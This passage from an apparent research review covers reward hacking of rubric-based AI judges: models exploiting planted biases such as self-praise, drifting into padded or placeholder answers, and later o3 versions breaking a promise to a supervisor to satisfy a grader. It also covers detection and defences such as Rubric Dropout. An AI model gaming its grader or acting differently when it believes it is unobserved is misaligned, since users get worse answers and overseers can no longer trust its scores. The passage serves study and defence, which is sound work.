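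The rubrics probably contributed to the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Judges usually prefer long answers, but that can't explain the panel's choice because it would have favoured the trained model.

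Wang and colleagues studied gaming under more controlled conditions by planting a known bias in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and added a bonus for responses with a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

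Training led these models to the weaknesses, but people can also deliberately write text to manipulate a judge. Jia and colleagues leave defences against this to future work.

### Detecting gaming and limiting it

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the trained model's own probabilities. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the probability it assigns to them falls when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, whereas the training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run.

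Gaming can also be detected from training logs. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, responses, rubrics and scores from the six runs with gaming, but did not tell it what the planted biases were. By comparing early responses with late ones, the agent located the start of gaming to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that read the logs one step at a time missed the gaming in three of the six runs.

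*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to limit gaming. Each training step left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that the same trick wouldn't earn a reward every time. The judge still scored all responses to a prompt on the same criteria. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses to separate test questions.

With the full rubric, Claude's score for Qwen3-8B on science questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. With half the criteria left out, the score peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. On medical questions, leaving out criteria raised the average score over the last 200 steps by only 2 points. Leaving out similar criteria together helped somewhat more. Giving more weight to the criteria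 that best separated the responses did worse than using no defence.

Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a much better model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. But finding the peak requires an independent judge or a signal like the probability gap. Other researchers try to fix the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training, and *CARE* (2026) rewrites or adds criteria as gaming appears.

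### Models that follow the grader's wishes

A model can exploit a judge's errors without knowing that a judge exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training also teaches models to act on what they believe the grader will reward, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

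A model that aims to satisfy the grader normally behaves like one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell these motives apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

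| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader far more often, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. In 14 coding tests involving harmless style preferences, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or OpenAI's leaders, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leaders, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

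The grader in these documents is automated and checks code, and it may not be a language model with a rubric. The late versions also hadn't received the safety training that a released model gets. The result still matters for prompted judges, because a model that does what the grader rewards can score well with a judge and behave differently when its context suggests that it isn't being graded.
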